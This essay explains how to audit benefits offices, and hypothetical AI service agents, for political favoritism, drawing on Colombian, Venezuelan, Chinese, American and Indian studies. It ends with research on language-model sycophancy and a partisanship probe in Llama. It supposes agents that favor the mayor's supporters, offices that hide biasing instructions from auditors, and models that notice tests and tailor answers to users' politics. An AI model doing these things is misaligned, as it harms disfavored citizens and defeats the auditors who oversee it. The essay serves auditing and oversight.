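A benefits office that favored the mayor's supporters would probably leave traces in its files, even if everyone involved kept quiet. Researchers have looked for such traces in Colombian poverty scores, Venezuelan food parcels, and the wages of Venezuelans who signed a petition. None of these studies involved AI, but an AI service agent that logs its work produces similar records, usually in more detail, so each study suggests ways to audit such an agent. The studies also show how such records can mislead.

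### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s Colombia built a scoring system called SISBEN to direct social spending to poor families. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighborhoods with a questionnaire, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (the poorest) to 100. In cities, families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance, and later for other programs, such as food for the elderly. The national government wrote the questionnaire and the software, while each municipality decided when to hold the interviews, ran them and typed in the answers.

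Formally, this is programmatic distribution. But Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the scores of about 18 million city residents from 1994 to 2003 and found signs that local politicians had exploited the system in two ways, one after the other.

At first the politicians used the timing of interviews. The number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections between 1994 and 1997. Many Colombians believed that an interview was enough to get benefits, so a mayor could please voters just by sending interviewers. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt. That seems fair, since holding an honest interview before an election doesn't change the score.

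Sometime after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 on, far more families had scores just below 47 than just above it. On the study's measure, the jump at the cutoff was between 0.02 and 0.08 in each year from 1994 to 1997, too small to distinguish from zero. It rose to 0.87 in 1998 and 1.68 in 2001. The election-time spikes in interviews faded after 1998. Once people understood that they needed a low score, an interview alone was a less attractive offer.

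The formula adds up points from about 24 questions on education, housing, household composition, income and utilities. In the weights that Camacho and Conover reproduce, a cement floor adds 3.70 points and a dirt floor adds none. If a family with a cement floor has a score of 50 and a clerk records a dirt floor instead, the score falls to 46.3 and the family gets health insurance.

Camacho and Conover considered several innocent explanations for the jump. The formula itself doesn't cause it, because the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers don't cluster at 47. They also found no jump when they applied the formula to national household surveys from 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to lie. This suggests that the jump didn't come from Colombia's 1999 recession pushing more families below the line. A shift by municipalities to poorer neighborhoods over time would have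 lowered scores generally, without a sharp break at 47. They roughly estimate that about three million of Colombia's 40 million people had their scores changed.

### Correct arithmetic on false answers

Auditors can check such a system by recalculating the scores from the recorded answers, as Camacho and Conover did. Their results matched the recorded scores for the housing and utilities parts in more than 99 percent of households, for the education part in 97.5 percent and for the demographic part in 88.6 percent. Most mismatches came from a single item, for which a clerk had to type in that year's minimum wage and could easily have entered the wrong one.

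The recalculated scores had the same jump at 47. In most municipalities, then, nobody had overwritten the final score, and the false information must have been in the answers. An audit of the formula alone would have found no problem, because the program was calculating correctly.

Recalculating the scores did reveal some clumsy cases. Four municipalities had recorded whole-number scores that the formula cannot produce, and all of these scores were below the cutoff. Another eight had given about 14,000 families a score of exactly zero, although almost no real family would have the lowest-scoring answer to every question.

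An AI service agent could have the same weakness. Suppose a language model reads applicants' payslips and explanations and enters their income, and ordinary software then applies the income limit. Rechecking the software's calculation would not reveal errors in the income the model entered. An auditor would need someone independent to work out income from the original documents for a random sample of files and compare the results with the model's entries. This could show, for example, that the model counts occasional earnings as regular income more often for opposition supporters. It would still miss a false letter from a neighborhood leader, which only a home visit or a second source could expose.

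Repeating the agent's work is harder than repeating a calculation, because the office has to keep the model version and instructions used for the original decision. Even then, a language model may produce a different result from the same file, so a few mismatches are weak evidence of favoritism. The auditor should check whether the mismatches tend to help one side.

Camacho and Conover also searched for copied answers. They looked for families with the same four component scores as another family in the same municipality and month, and flagged the municipalities and months where such families made up an unusually large share. This gave them about 415,000 people, 97 percent of whom had scores below 47, compared with 50 percent of people in a 1993 national household survey.

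One municipality had supposedly interviewed about 45,000 people in a single day. They lived in different neighborhoods, but they all had a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk appeared on all the records, which suggests that someone organized the fraud centrally. Neighbors who copied each other's answers could not have produced this pattern. Some of the other duplicates may be innocent, since poor families on the same street can all have dirt floors and lack the same appliances.

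AI removes some of these clues. An AI agent could process 45,000 people in a day, which no team of interviewers can, and it would be normal for the same agent to appear on every file. Forgers can also use a language model to give each invented family its own story and a slightly different income, so a search for exact duplicates would catch only careless forgeries. Auditors would probably do better to look for details that are harder to vary, such as many applications that share a bank account or rely on the same person to vouch for them.

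### What a jump at the cutoff means

The simplest density test counts cases very close to the cutoff, where a case should be about equally likely to fall on either side. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) uses an example with 100 cases, 53 of them on one side. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 62 percent of the time, so there is no reason for suspicion. If 70 of the 100 cases were on one side, chance would be a poor explanation, because it would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in 10,000 times.

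A jump still doesn't show who caused it. Bugni, Crippa and Restrepo (2026), in *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs*, warn that a failed test does not identify the mechanism, and that scores can pass the test without being sound. Applicants are often the obvious suspects. *Selecting Subpopulations for Causal Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2022) finds some evidence of a jump at the income limit for Bolsa Família, Brazil's cash benefit for poor families. Earlier researchers had interpreted a similar jump as a sign that people worked less to qualify. In Colombia, stories circulated of families hiding their possessions or borrowing children for the interview. Camacho and Conover think this could explain lower scores in general, but not why a jump appeared at exactly 47 just after officials learned the formula.

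Round numbers can also cause a pile-up. In *Discretion at the Margin*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) studied Colombian public contracts, which officials can award by a quick and simple procedure if the estimated value is below a limit. They found 49,631 more purchases just below the limit than a smooth distribution would contain. Officials like round budgets, so some of these purchases might have gathered at a round number near the limit. But the limit rises every January with the minimum wage, and the pile-up moved with it. If a benefits office adjusts its income line for inflation each year, auditors could likewise check whether a pile-up moves with the line.

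The best evidence that politics was behind the jump in SISBEN scores is that the jump was larger where mayoral races were closer, but only in the six months before an election. In the 2010 version of their paper, Camacho and Conover estimate that the jump was about 0.18 standard deviations larger where the previous winner's margin was 18 percentage points smaller. They found no such pattern in the preceding six months or in the same months a year earlier. Mayors could not run for a second consecutive term, but they could help their party or prepare to run for another office.

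The effect is modest, however, and the estimate is based on only 132 observations. The finding may not apply to other benefits. In the contracts data, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that a mayor's margin of victory did not predict how many purchases clustered below the limit.

The SISBEN data also don't include anyone's politics. A mayor who lowers the score of every family near the eligibility cutoff is misusing public money to win an election, but not choosing recipients by their political support. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that much depends on whether people got in through connections. So their study is strong evidence of manipulation but much weaker evidence of clientelism.

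A density test could miss clientelism entirely. The test works if everyone who alters scores pushes them in the same direction. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) describes how it fails if one teacher lifts some students over a cutoff while another pushes other students below it, since the two changes can cancel out. A mayor who rewards supporters and punishes opponents also alters scores in both directions. Suppose 100 supporters and 100 opponents have true scores close to the line, with half of each group on either side. If the mayor's staff then make 20 more supporters eligible and 20 more opponents ineligible, there are still 100 people on each side.

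| Applicants close to the line | Just eligible | Just ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 70 | 30 |
| Opponents | 30 | 70 |
| All | 100 | 100 |

A test on all 200 applicants finds an even split, while separate tests for supporters and opponents would each find an uneven one. An auditor without information on individuals' politics could compare neighborhoods that vote differently. Bugni and colleagues address a related problem in which eligibility depends on several measures, such as income and savings. Too many cases in one place can then cancel out too few in another, so the researchers group the cases near the boundary into clusters and test each cluster separately.

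A density test is also more likely to catch favoritism that somebody ordered than favoritism that an AI agent learned. A clerk who alters a score usually has a reason to move it just past the cutoff. An agent that had learned to read supporters' circumstances a little more sympathetically might lower all their scores by three points, including those of families far from the cutoff, which would not create a break at 47. The test also can't be used where benefits aren't decided by a score, as with the emergency fund in the earlier example.

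Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and formula in 2003 and kept the formula secret. Secrecy makes sense when clerks might manipulate scores, because they can't aim for a cutoff without knowing how the points add up. It would do little against someone who controls an AI agent and can look up the formula, and it would prevent citizens and outside auditors from checking the results.

### Who accepts the offer

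An auditor who knows recipients' politics can still be badly misled by counting how many of them support the government, as Rodríguez (2024) proves in *How Clientelism Works*. Suppose a town has 500 supporters of the mayor and 500 opponents, and the benefits office offers all of them a food parcel on the same terms. All the supporters accept, but only 200 opponents do, perhaps because the others don't want to owe the mayor anything. Supporters then make up 71 percent of the 700 recipients, although the office did not target anyone.

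The supporters' share can even fall while the office is trying harder to buy votes. If the mayor makes the parcels bigger before an election and 350 opponents now accept, supporters make up only 59 percent of recipients. An auditor tracking this percentage would think the office had become fairer. Rodríguez's criticism applies to much of the older evidence that parties favor core voters, since most of it compares who received benefits without separating the offer from its acceptance.

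Self-selection can still be a product of clientelism or favoritism. In Rodríguez's model, the government offers a benefit in return for a promise to vote for it, which is clientelism even if everyone gets the same offer. Supporters accept more readily because they give up nothing by promising. Opponents might also not apply because the office turned down their neighbors last year, in which case the gap in applications is a result of favoritism.

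An office could use an AI agent's logs to distinguish some of these possibilities if it recorded whom the agent told about a benefit, who applied and whom it approved. In the example, the approval rate is 100 percent for both groups. Equal approval rates are reassuring but could still hide favoritism. If opponents expect a refusal, perhaps only those with very strong cases will apply, and a fair office would then approve opponents more often than supporters. A paired test avoids this problem because the auditor writes the applications.

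### An unexpected election in Barinas

Rodríguez avoided self-selection by using a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that affects one group and not a similar one. Venezuela held regional elections on November 21, 2021. In Barinas, the home state of the late president Hugo Chávez, the opposition candidate for governor was ahead in preliminary results when the Supreme Court stopped the count and ordered a new election for January 9. The decision surprised eight of the ten political journalists Rodríguez interviewed. For almost six weeks, the government had a strong reason to please voters in Barinas, while the election was over in neighboring Apure, a similar state where the governing party had narrowly won.

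The benefit was a subsidized food parcel from the CLAP program, which reaches around 90 percent of Venezuelan households. Pro-government organizations appoint most members of the local committees that run it. Each distributor usually serves no more than 15 families, so they can easily learn who attends which rallies. The government also encourages recipients to register through the electronic system behind its Fatherland card. Officials have denied any political bias, but one committee member defended giving supporters priority when food was short, saying the food came from President Maduro, "so we have to be grateful, no?"

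In March 2022, interviewers asked 2,500 heads of household in the two states how many parcels they had received and how they had voted. Rodríguez compared the changes over time in Barinas with those in Apure and estimated that the repeat election multiplied a household's odds of getting at least one parcel by 3.9. If half of households would have received a parcel without the repeat election, about 80 percent received one with it. The number of parcels rose by about 28 percent, though this result is only borderline significant. Households in Barinas also had nearly four times the odds of reporting that their December parcels had come early.

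People who had voted for third parties in November gained the most. They were likely to receive 26 percent more parcels than people who had voted for the governing party. Voters for the main opposition coalition gained about as much as governing-party voters did. Swing-voter theories predict this pattern, but it doesn't show that swing voters receive more in normal times, because the study measures only what the election changed. Rodríguez accepts that core supporters are overrepresented among recipients of such programs.

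These findings call for caution because people had to remember deliveries from months earlier, and some may have been afraid to report how they voted. The sample covers only 11 municipalities, so it is hard to judge how much of the result could be due to chance. In the raw figures, the share of households receiving parcels rose in both states between the two elections, and it rose less in Barinas. The estimate of an overall increase therefore depends partly on how fast deliveries in Barinas dropped after the election. For third-party voters, the raw figures match the estimates in showing a bigger rise in Barinas, so the finding about who gained is more convincing than the finding that deliveries increased overall.

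The opposition won the election by 14 points, so if the parcels were meant to win it, they failed. They didn't lead to complaints either, and households in Barinas were no more likely than those in Apure to say that access to parcels depended on politics. An office that relied on complaints to find favoritism would probably have found nothing, perhaps because people who receive extra food have little reason to object.

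An auditor could repeat this comparison using an AI agent's logs, without depending on anyone's memory. The auditor would compare a town with an election to a similar town without one, looking at how many people the agent approved each week, how long they waited and how many it contacted without being asked. The second town is important because applications can rise before an election for ordinary reasons, such as a campaign reminding people that a benefit exists or the election falling when heating bills are high.

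The period under review should also start before any pre-election restrictions take effect. Colombia bans most contracts without competitive bidding in the four months before a presidential election. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that such contracts fell by 95 percent during the ban but had risen by 209 percent in the two weeks before it. An auditor who looked only at the months of the ban would have seen almost perfect compliance. Small purchases, which remained legal, increased by 18 percent during the ban, so some of the contracting appears to have moved to that procedure.

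Comparisons around elections can't detect favoritism that continues at the same level all year, because it causes no spike at election time. Parties may well deliver benefits between elections to keep campaign promises. If two towns being compared use the same AI agent, an instruction meant to please voters in one may also change decisions in the other, which would shrink the difference between them. In a national election, there may be no unaffected town to use for comparison.

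If the office has kept the agent's earlier version and instructions, an auditor can run the same files through the old and new versions and see whose results changed, which was never possible with clerks.

### The Maisanta list

Almost two decades before the government's motives changed in Barinas, a different episode in Venezuela changed what officials knew about citizens. Starting in late 2002, opponents of Hugo Chávez organized three petitions for a vote on removing him, and more than 4.7 million people signed at least one. A billboard in Caracas read, "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not," and a pro-government legislator put the names of signers on his website.

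In spring 2004, the list from the third petition became part of an easy-to-use computer program called Maisanta, which covered all 12.4 million registered voters. When a user entered a voter's identity card number, the program showed the voter's name and address, whether they had signed the petition, and whether they took part in several of the government's social programs. After Chávez won the recall vote in August 2004, the program spread widely through public offices.

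Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, used the same database to measure what happened to the signers. They matched it to national household surveys by sex, date of birth and small district. After the list circulated, the earnings of people it identified as opponents of Chávez fell 5 percent, and their employment rate fell 1.3 percentage points. Before that, signers had earned almost 10 percent more than other people, a gap that had been roughly constant for years.

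Hsieh and colleagues found no similar loss among people who hadn't signed and worked in the same occupations or industries. That makes it less likely that the economy had turned against the kinds of workers who signed, who were somewhat better educated than average. The 2009 version of their paper has stronger evidence. People who signed the third petition, the only one that appeared in Maisanta, lost about 9 percent of their earnings, while those who signed only the earlier petitions lost nothing, although their names had also been on the internet. Being on a public list apparently did much less harm than being in a program that any official could search in seconds. The comparison isn't perfect, since the earnings of third-petition signers had already fallen by about 3 percent in 2003 and 2004.

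Signers also became 1.7 percentage points less likely to work in the public sector, a drop of about a tenth, and more likely to work informally. Taking away public jobs because of people's politics is patronage in reverse. But some signers may have resigned or lost private-sector jobs, and the surveys can't show which officials looked up which names. The study also doesn't measure whether signers lost benefits, even though Maisanta displayed their participation in social programs.

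To run the equivalent check on an AI agent, an auditor first needs the date when it gained access to political information, whether through a party register or a new link to another agency's database. The auditor can then compare how people on the list fared before and after that date, using people who were not on it as the comparison group. Logs could also provide direct evidence that the list was consulted, which was missing in Venezuela. If they show that the agent opened a petition list while assessing a request for food assistance, the auditor has little need for a statistical comparison.

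This approach would miss an agent that guesses people's politics from their address or the way they write, because there would be no lookup to find and perhaps no clear starting date. It would also miss people who had already kept quiet out of fear. Venezuelans who wanted to sign but worried about their jobs would appear in the data as people who hadn't signed and hadn't been harmed.

Several of these checks are themselves dangerous because they require someone to know who supports whom. An auditor who joins party records to benefit files has built something very similar to Maisanta. A safer arrangement would be for a body outside the government's control to hold the political data, do the matching itself and publish only totals. Using election results by neighborhood would avoid the need for a list of individuals, but could not reveal favoritism within a neighborhood.

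## Field experiments on how officials answer citizens

Auditors invent the applicants in a paired test, so they don't need a list of real people's politics. Researchers have tested officials this way in several countries and have found ethnic bias more consistently than favoritism toward political supporters.

### How a paired test works

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether clerks at the benefits office favor the mayor's party. She writes a message that a real applicant might send, such as one from a man who has lost his job and asks how to apply to the emergency fund. In a second version, he adds a sentence saying that he belongs to the mayor's party. Ideally the first version has an extra sentence too, perhaps about a gardening club, so that the messages are about the same length.

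The auditor randomly assigns each clerk one of the two versions. With enough clerks, the two groups will have similar workloads, tempers and politics, so if the gap in their responses is larger than chance would produce, the sentence about the party must have caused it. The auditor records whether each clerk replied, how long the reply took and how much it helped. Grading helpfulness takes judgment, so the graders shouldn't know which version the clerk received.

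Each clerk usually receives only one version, since a clerk who got the same story from both a party member and a gardener would become suspicious. The test therefore measures the average gap between two groups of clerks and can't show that any particular clerk is biased.

### Loyalty and threats in China

Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested whether loyalty to the Chinese Communist Party helps people who ask for welfare. They posted requests on the official web forums of 2,103 county governments, nearly three quarters of the counties in China. In every request, a man wrote that he and his wife had lost their jobs and were supporting his sick mother and a son at school. He said their residential committee had told him they weren't eligible for Dibao, a cash benefit for households below a locally set income line, and he asked the county's leaders to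 help.

A quarter of the counties received only this story. In each of the others, the man added either a hint that he and others in the same position would figure out what they could do together, a warning that he would report the problem to higher officials, or a statement that he was a long-standing party member who had always followed the party's leadership. The researchers checked for replies after 10 and 20 business days.

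| What the applicant added | Requests | Replies | Replies with detailed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 519 | 166 (32%) | 91 (18%) |
| Hint of collective action | 525 | 221 (42%) | 133 (25%) |
| Threat to complain to higher officials | 531 | 215 (40%) | 121 (23%) |
| Claim of party loyalty | 528 | 190 (36%) | 93 (18%) |

The hint of collective action raised the reply rate by 10 percentage points, and the threat to complain raised it by 8. The claim of loyalty raised it by 4 points, which could easily be chance, but a larger effect is also possible because the data fit anything from a 2-point penalty to a bonus of nearly 10 points. The content of the replies is better evidence that claiming loyalty didn't help. Requests claiming Party membership received 24 more replies than requests with no addition, but only two of the extra replies contained detailed information, and most of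 the rest referred the man to another office. None of the additions made replies noticeably faster.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a party member with real influence would not be asking for welfare on a public forum. Another possible reason is that officials did not believe the claim of loyalty, since anyone can type one. An AI service agent with access to the party's membership records could verify the claim. Auditors should therefore vary both the applicant's record and what the applicant writes, because an agent might ignore the claim but still respond to the record.

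Loyalty did bring more replies in counties whose forums had been active in the previous month. The researchers examined several subgroups, so this may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to treat the overall result as final. The experiment also measured only written answers, so it can't show whether party members find it easier to get Dibao itself.

An outsider who read only the forums would have misjudged how officials responded to threats. About three quarters of the replies to the hint of collective action were public, compared with 64 percent of the replies to the threat to complain to higher authorities. The researchers think officials answered threats to complain more privately to keep bad news from spreading. Auditors who examined only an AI agent's public answers could make a similar mistake.

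### Who can afford to complain

The threat to complain worked in China even though no complaint followed. *Squeaky Wheels and Inequality in Bureaucratic Service Provision* (Slough 2022) explains how expecting complaints can lead officials to treat citizens unequally. In Slough's model, an official decides how hard to work on a request, a citizen who gets nothing decides whether to complain, and a politician decides how closely to check the official's work.

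If neither the official nor the politician has favorites, the chance that the official delivers the service is (S + q) / (cost of the official's effort × cost of the politician's checks). S is what the politician gains from correcting a failure, and q is 1 if the citizen would complain and 0 if not. If S is 0.5, the official's cost is 1 and the politician's cost is 4, the official delivers the service to 37.5 percent of citizens who would complain and 12.5 percent of those who wouldn't. The politician's checks then correct some failures, raising the shares who get the service to about 61 and 23 percent. Complaining is worthwhile only if it costs the citizen less than the expected gain, so a poor person who would lose a day's pay by complaining may stay quiet.

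Slough tested the theory with phone calls to the Colombian officials who run SISBEN and a cash transfer program, varying the callers' accents and social class, among other things. Lower-class callers received substantially less information than lower-middle-class callers, although both programs exist mainly for the poor. The bias disappeared for tasks that politicians were unlikely to check, which suggests that dislike of poor people was not the main cause.

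This isn't clientelism, but the same model shows how clientelism could influence a clerk with no political preferences. If the mayor acts on complaints from supporters and ignores the rest, clerks who want to avoid trouble will work harder for supporters without being told to. An office could reproduce this in an AI agent by tuning it to reduce the number of complaints the mayor takes up. The agent would then learn to help the people whose complaints the mayor acts on.

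### Party and race in American legislatures

Elected politicians have a more direct reason to help their supporters. For *Do Politicians Racially Discriminate Against Constituents?*, Butler and Broockman (2011) emailed 4,859 American state legislators a month before the 2008 election with a question about registering to vote. The emails came from either Jake Mueller, a name that suggests a white man, or DeShawn Jackson, a name that suggests a black man. The sender asked about voting in Democratic primaries, Republican primaries or primaries generally, so there were six versions.

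Legislators in both parties favored their own side. Democratic legislators were about 5 points more likely to answer someone interested in Democratic primaries than someone interested in Republican ones. Republicans favored their own voters by 4.3 points, although that gap is less certain. The two preferences canceled out in the average across all legislators, which made it look as if there were no partisan bias.

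The same could happen in an audit of an AI agent that a company sells to many towns. If the agent favored supporters of whichever party ran each town, a test that pooled the towns and compared the two parties' supporters could miss the favoritism. The auditor should instead compare supporters of each town's government with its opponents.

When the emails mentioned no party, legislators replied to 60.5 percent of those from Jake and 55.3 percent of those from DeShawn. Black Americans mostly vote Democratic, so Republican legislators might have ignored DeShawn because they took him for a Democrat. Butler and Broockman could check this because they varied party and race separately. Republicans answered DeShawn 8.1 percentage points less often than Jake when the email named no party, and 4.8 points less often when it named one. Guesses about party might explain about 40 percent of the gap, but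 the difference between 8.1 and 4.8 points could be due to chance.

The legislators' own race mattered more. White Democrats and white Republicans both answered DeShawn about 7 percentage points less often, while minority Democrats answered him 16.5 points more often. This looks like demographic bias rather than a calculation about votes. An auditor who varied only ethnicity, or only party, could not have distinguished between these explanations.

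According to *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry in Exposure*, researchers commonly state the sender's party in every message to separate the effect of race from the effect of what officials infer from it. This works only if officials read far enough to see the party. The sender's name was visible at once, but the party came in the second paragraph, so a legislator who deleted the email on seeing the name never learned the sender's party. This should be less of a problem in tests of AI agents, because a language model normally processes the whole message.

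### Where officials did not favor their supporters

Experiments have found less favoritism among the officials who run elections, who are supposed to be neutral, than among legislators, who need votes. *Partisanship, Bureaucratic Responsiveness, and Election Administration* reports on emails sent to local election clerks in Wisconsin in 2014. Clerks were somewhat more likely to answer people who mentioned a party than people who didn't, mainly because they answered Republicans more often. The evidence that clerks favored their own party's voters was mixed.

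In 2020, when accusations of election fraud were common, local election officials replied to 76 percent of test emails, and the reply rate did not differ with the writer's politics. However, *Was There Partisan Bias In The Local Administration of the 2020 Elections?* found that the voting methods officials mentioned varied with the partisanship of both the area and the email. Officials may simply have guessed what each voter wanted to know, but a voter who never hears about postal ballots still has one fewer option.

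Jenkins et al. (2020) also found no clear advantage for political donors on average. They requested council members' emails from American municipalities under freedom of information rules, writing either as a donor or as an engaged citizen.

In *Clients and Constituents* (2019), Bussell found that state and national legislators in India spend much of their time helping individual citizens without asking for political support in return. This is the most surprising evidence, because political scientists often describe India as a "patronage democracy". Bussell used surveys and field experiments, and also followed politicians through their working days. In *The Politics of Claim-Making in India* (2021), a review of Bussell's book, Maiorano notes that the politicians reported an average of 366 visitors and 342 phone calls a week. Politicians who deal with that many people can hardly find out how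 each of them votes.

Bussell argues that the legislators benefit from a personal reputation for helpfulness, which they can keep if they change parties, as Indian politicians often do. They still use patronage, mainly through party workers and village officials, and some citizens appeal to the legislators directly because these local networks have left them out. In the state of Karnataka, 89 percent of those who asked a legislator for help said they got what they wanted, compared with 69 percent of those who asked a local politician. The two groups may have asked for different things, so the gap doesn't prove that legislators are more effective.

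Favoritism and even-handed help can therefore exist at different levels of the same system. A test of Indian legislators alone would miss the favoritism below them. The appeals also protect citizens, and a government could weaken that protection by accident if it used the same AI agent for local decisions and for appeals, because citizens whom the agent had treated unfairly would be appealing to that same agent.

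These results are encouraging, but most of the experiments involved requests for information, which an official can give to one person without leaving less for anyone else. Emergency grants are different because the fund can run out. A clerk who answers everyone's questions politely might still save the last grant for a friend, so the absence of favoritism in replies is only weak evidence that officials distribute money fairly.

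None of these experiments varied deference separately from politics. In the Chinese experiment, the man who claimed loyalty both identified himself as a party member and stressed his obedience, and all four versions of the request addressed a "respected leader" and ended with thanks. To separate deference from politics, an auditor would need four versions of a request, from a grateful supporter, a rude supporter, a grateful opponent and a rude opponent.

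### What the experiments show together

*How Responsive are Political Elites?* (Costa 2017) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 41 experiments, 33 of them American. Officials answered 53 percent of messages on average, and rates in individual experiments ranged from 19 to 79 percent. In the 19 experiments that also graded the replies, about 45 percent of messages received a good reply.

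Members of ethnic minorities were 9 percentage points less likely to get an answer. When Costa compared messages within the same experiment, the gap fell to about 5 points, which is probably the fairer figure. Two large American experiments had similar results. Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2017), in *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*, wrote to more than 19,000 local services and found that senders with black names were almost 4 points less likely to get a reply than those with white names, and that the replies they got were less cordial. *What Do I Need to Vote?* covered more than 7,000 election officials and found that people with Latino names received fewer and worse replies.

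Costa could not do the same for politics, because too few experiments varied whether the citizen and official shared a party. The evidence on partisan favoritism therefore comes from individual studies with conflicting results.

A Swedish experiment that Costa left out may be the most relevant to AI. Swedish officials must by law answer every request and treat all requests equally, and they replied to nearly all the requests in the experiment. An AI service agent will usually answer everyone too, even where no law requires it. Auditors would then learn almost nothing about favoritism from reply rates, the main outcome in most of this research, and would have to compare what the agent tells people and what it decides.

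### How many requests a test needs

Small gaps are hard to detect. To compare two reply rates, p₁ and p₂, an auditor needs about this many requests in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, or an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap. If officials answer 50 percent of neutral requests and 45 percent of requests from opponents, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 requests per group. A 10-point gap would need about 380 per group, and a 2-point gap about 9,800.

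By this standard, several well-known experiments were small. Butler and Broockman had about 810 emails per name in the comparison where the emails mentioned no party, so they would have missed a real gap of 5 points roughly half the time. Detecting the 4-point effect of loyalty in China would have taken about 2,200 counties per group. China has fewer than 2,900 counties, so an experiment that sent one request per county could not have been large enough.

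### Testing one agent many times

Some of this is much easier with an AI agent. It can answer thousands of requests overnight, and if it keeps no memory between conversations, the auditor can send it both versions of the same application without arousing suspicion. Differences between applicants then no longer affect the comparison. Suppose the agent decides 90 percent of the pairs identically, favors the supporter in 7.5 percent and favors the opponent in 2.5 percent. The gap is again 5 points, but detecting it takes only about 310 pairs, or 620 requests instead of 3,120.

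Such a test can also easily mislead an auditor, because running one agent 1,560 times on the same few files yields little new information. In China, by contrast, each request went to a different county government, which made its own decision. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per file and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the variation in the measured gap that comes from the file rather than from chance. If an auditor runs 10 pairs of files 156 times each and ρ is 0.5, the 1,560 runs provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. Writing more files would help far more than rerunning the same ones.

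Even a large and varied set of files tests only one agent, with one version of the model and one set of instructions. The Chinese experiment supports conclusions about county governments in general, but a fair result for one town's agent is weak evidence about the next town's, and it may not hold for the same agent after an update. But a gap in the agent's decisions affects everyone it serves, while an applicant at a traditional office might happen to get a fair clerk. Models can also sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which would make the results less reliable.

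### The cost of fictitious requests

Paired tests deceive officials and take up time they could use to help real citizens. If a clerk needs 10 minutes to answer each request, a test with 3,120 requests takes 520 hours, or 13 weeks of full-time work. Butler and Broockman tried to limit the burden by asking a simple question, and the median reply was only about 49 words. They also kept the legislators' identities secret, partly because each legislator had received only one version of the message, so nobody could know how that legislator would have answered a different version.

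Chen and colleagues took similar care. They chose a common topic, posted after China's busy annual political meetings, and worded the threat of collective action mildly. They also decided not to tell officials about the experiment afterward, partly to save them time and partly so that they would keep taking real requests seriously. But when a forum required a telephone number, an address or an identity number, the researchers generated one at random. A random telephone number can belong to a real person, which is worrying when the message hints at collective action in an authoritarian state.

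Sending fictitious applications for money raises harder problems than sending questions, because the applications can lead to payments for people who don't exist or delay a real family's grant. An office that uses an AI agent can avoid most of these problems by letting auditors test a copy that isn't connected to the payment system, which they can do without deceiving anyone or lengthening the queue.

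Because the office supplies the copy, a mayor's staff who had told the live agent to favor supporters could remove that instruction from the copy before the auditors arrived. Auditors could guard against this by also sending a few requests to the live system, or by running old files from the live agent's logs through the copy and checking that the decisions match.

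## Experiments on whether language models serve users differently by politics

Researchers have tested language models on a much larger scale than would be possible in experiments on officials. Nearly all of these tests measured what the models said about politics, so they show more about whether models agree with users than about how well models serve them. Models often infer a user's politics, and many adjust their answers to match. A smaller and less reliable set of tests, on computer code, suggests that models can also do worse work for groups that a government dislikes.

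### How a model comes to adapt to its user

A model can treat supporters and opponents differently only if it can tell them apart, and a short text can be enough for that. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, one at a time, and asked for each author's party. The model was right 64.4 percent of the time, although many of the tweets were not about politics.

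An assistant with a memory can also carry a user's politics from one conversation to the next. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) told ChatGPT accounts where the user stood on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs, without naming a party, then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. The answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often for the user with typically Republican views, and "democracy" and "global" more often for the user with typically Democratic views. Eight questions to one version of ChatGPT are not much evidence, but a government assistant with a similar memory could bring a remark about the mayor from a chat about parking into a later chat about food assistance.

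Training helps explain why a model would act on such information. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes the usual stages. A model first learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, and then learns from sample questions and answers how to respond to a request. Next, developers have it write several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. The developers train a second model to predict these rankings and adjust the first one so that its answers score well. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree even when the agreeable answer is less accurate, which accounts for much of its sycophancy.

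In a benefits office, applicants or supervisors could rate the agent. Tuning it on applicants' ratings would probably make it too lenient with everyone, so supervisors' ratings are the greater danger if the supervisors owe their jobs to the mayor.

### A partisan direction inside Llama

Tam also looked for the place where Llama represents partisanship. As the model processes a text, each of its 32 layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to separate Republican tweets from Democratic ones using only these numbers. The probe multiplies each number h by a weight w and adds up the results:

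score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

The weights define a direction in the space of possible lists, and texts with higher scores lie further toward its Republican end. At layer 18, a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94 percent of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 64.4 percent above, because the probe learned from labeled examples and only has to rank two tweets. Still, Llama evidently encodes more political information than its answers show. An auditor who asks an agent to guess an applicant's party may therefore underestimate how much political information the agent has encoded.

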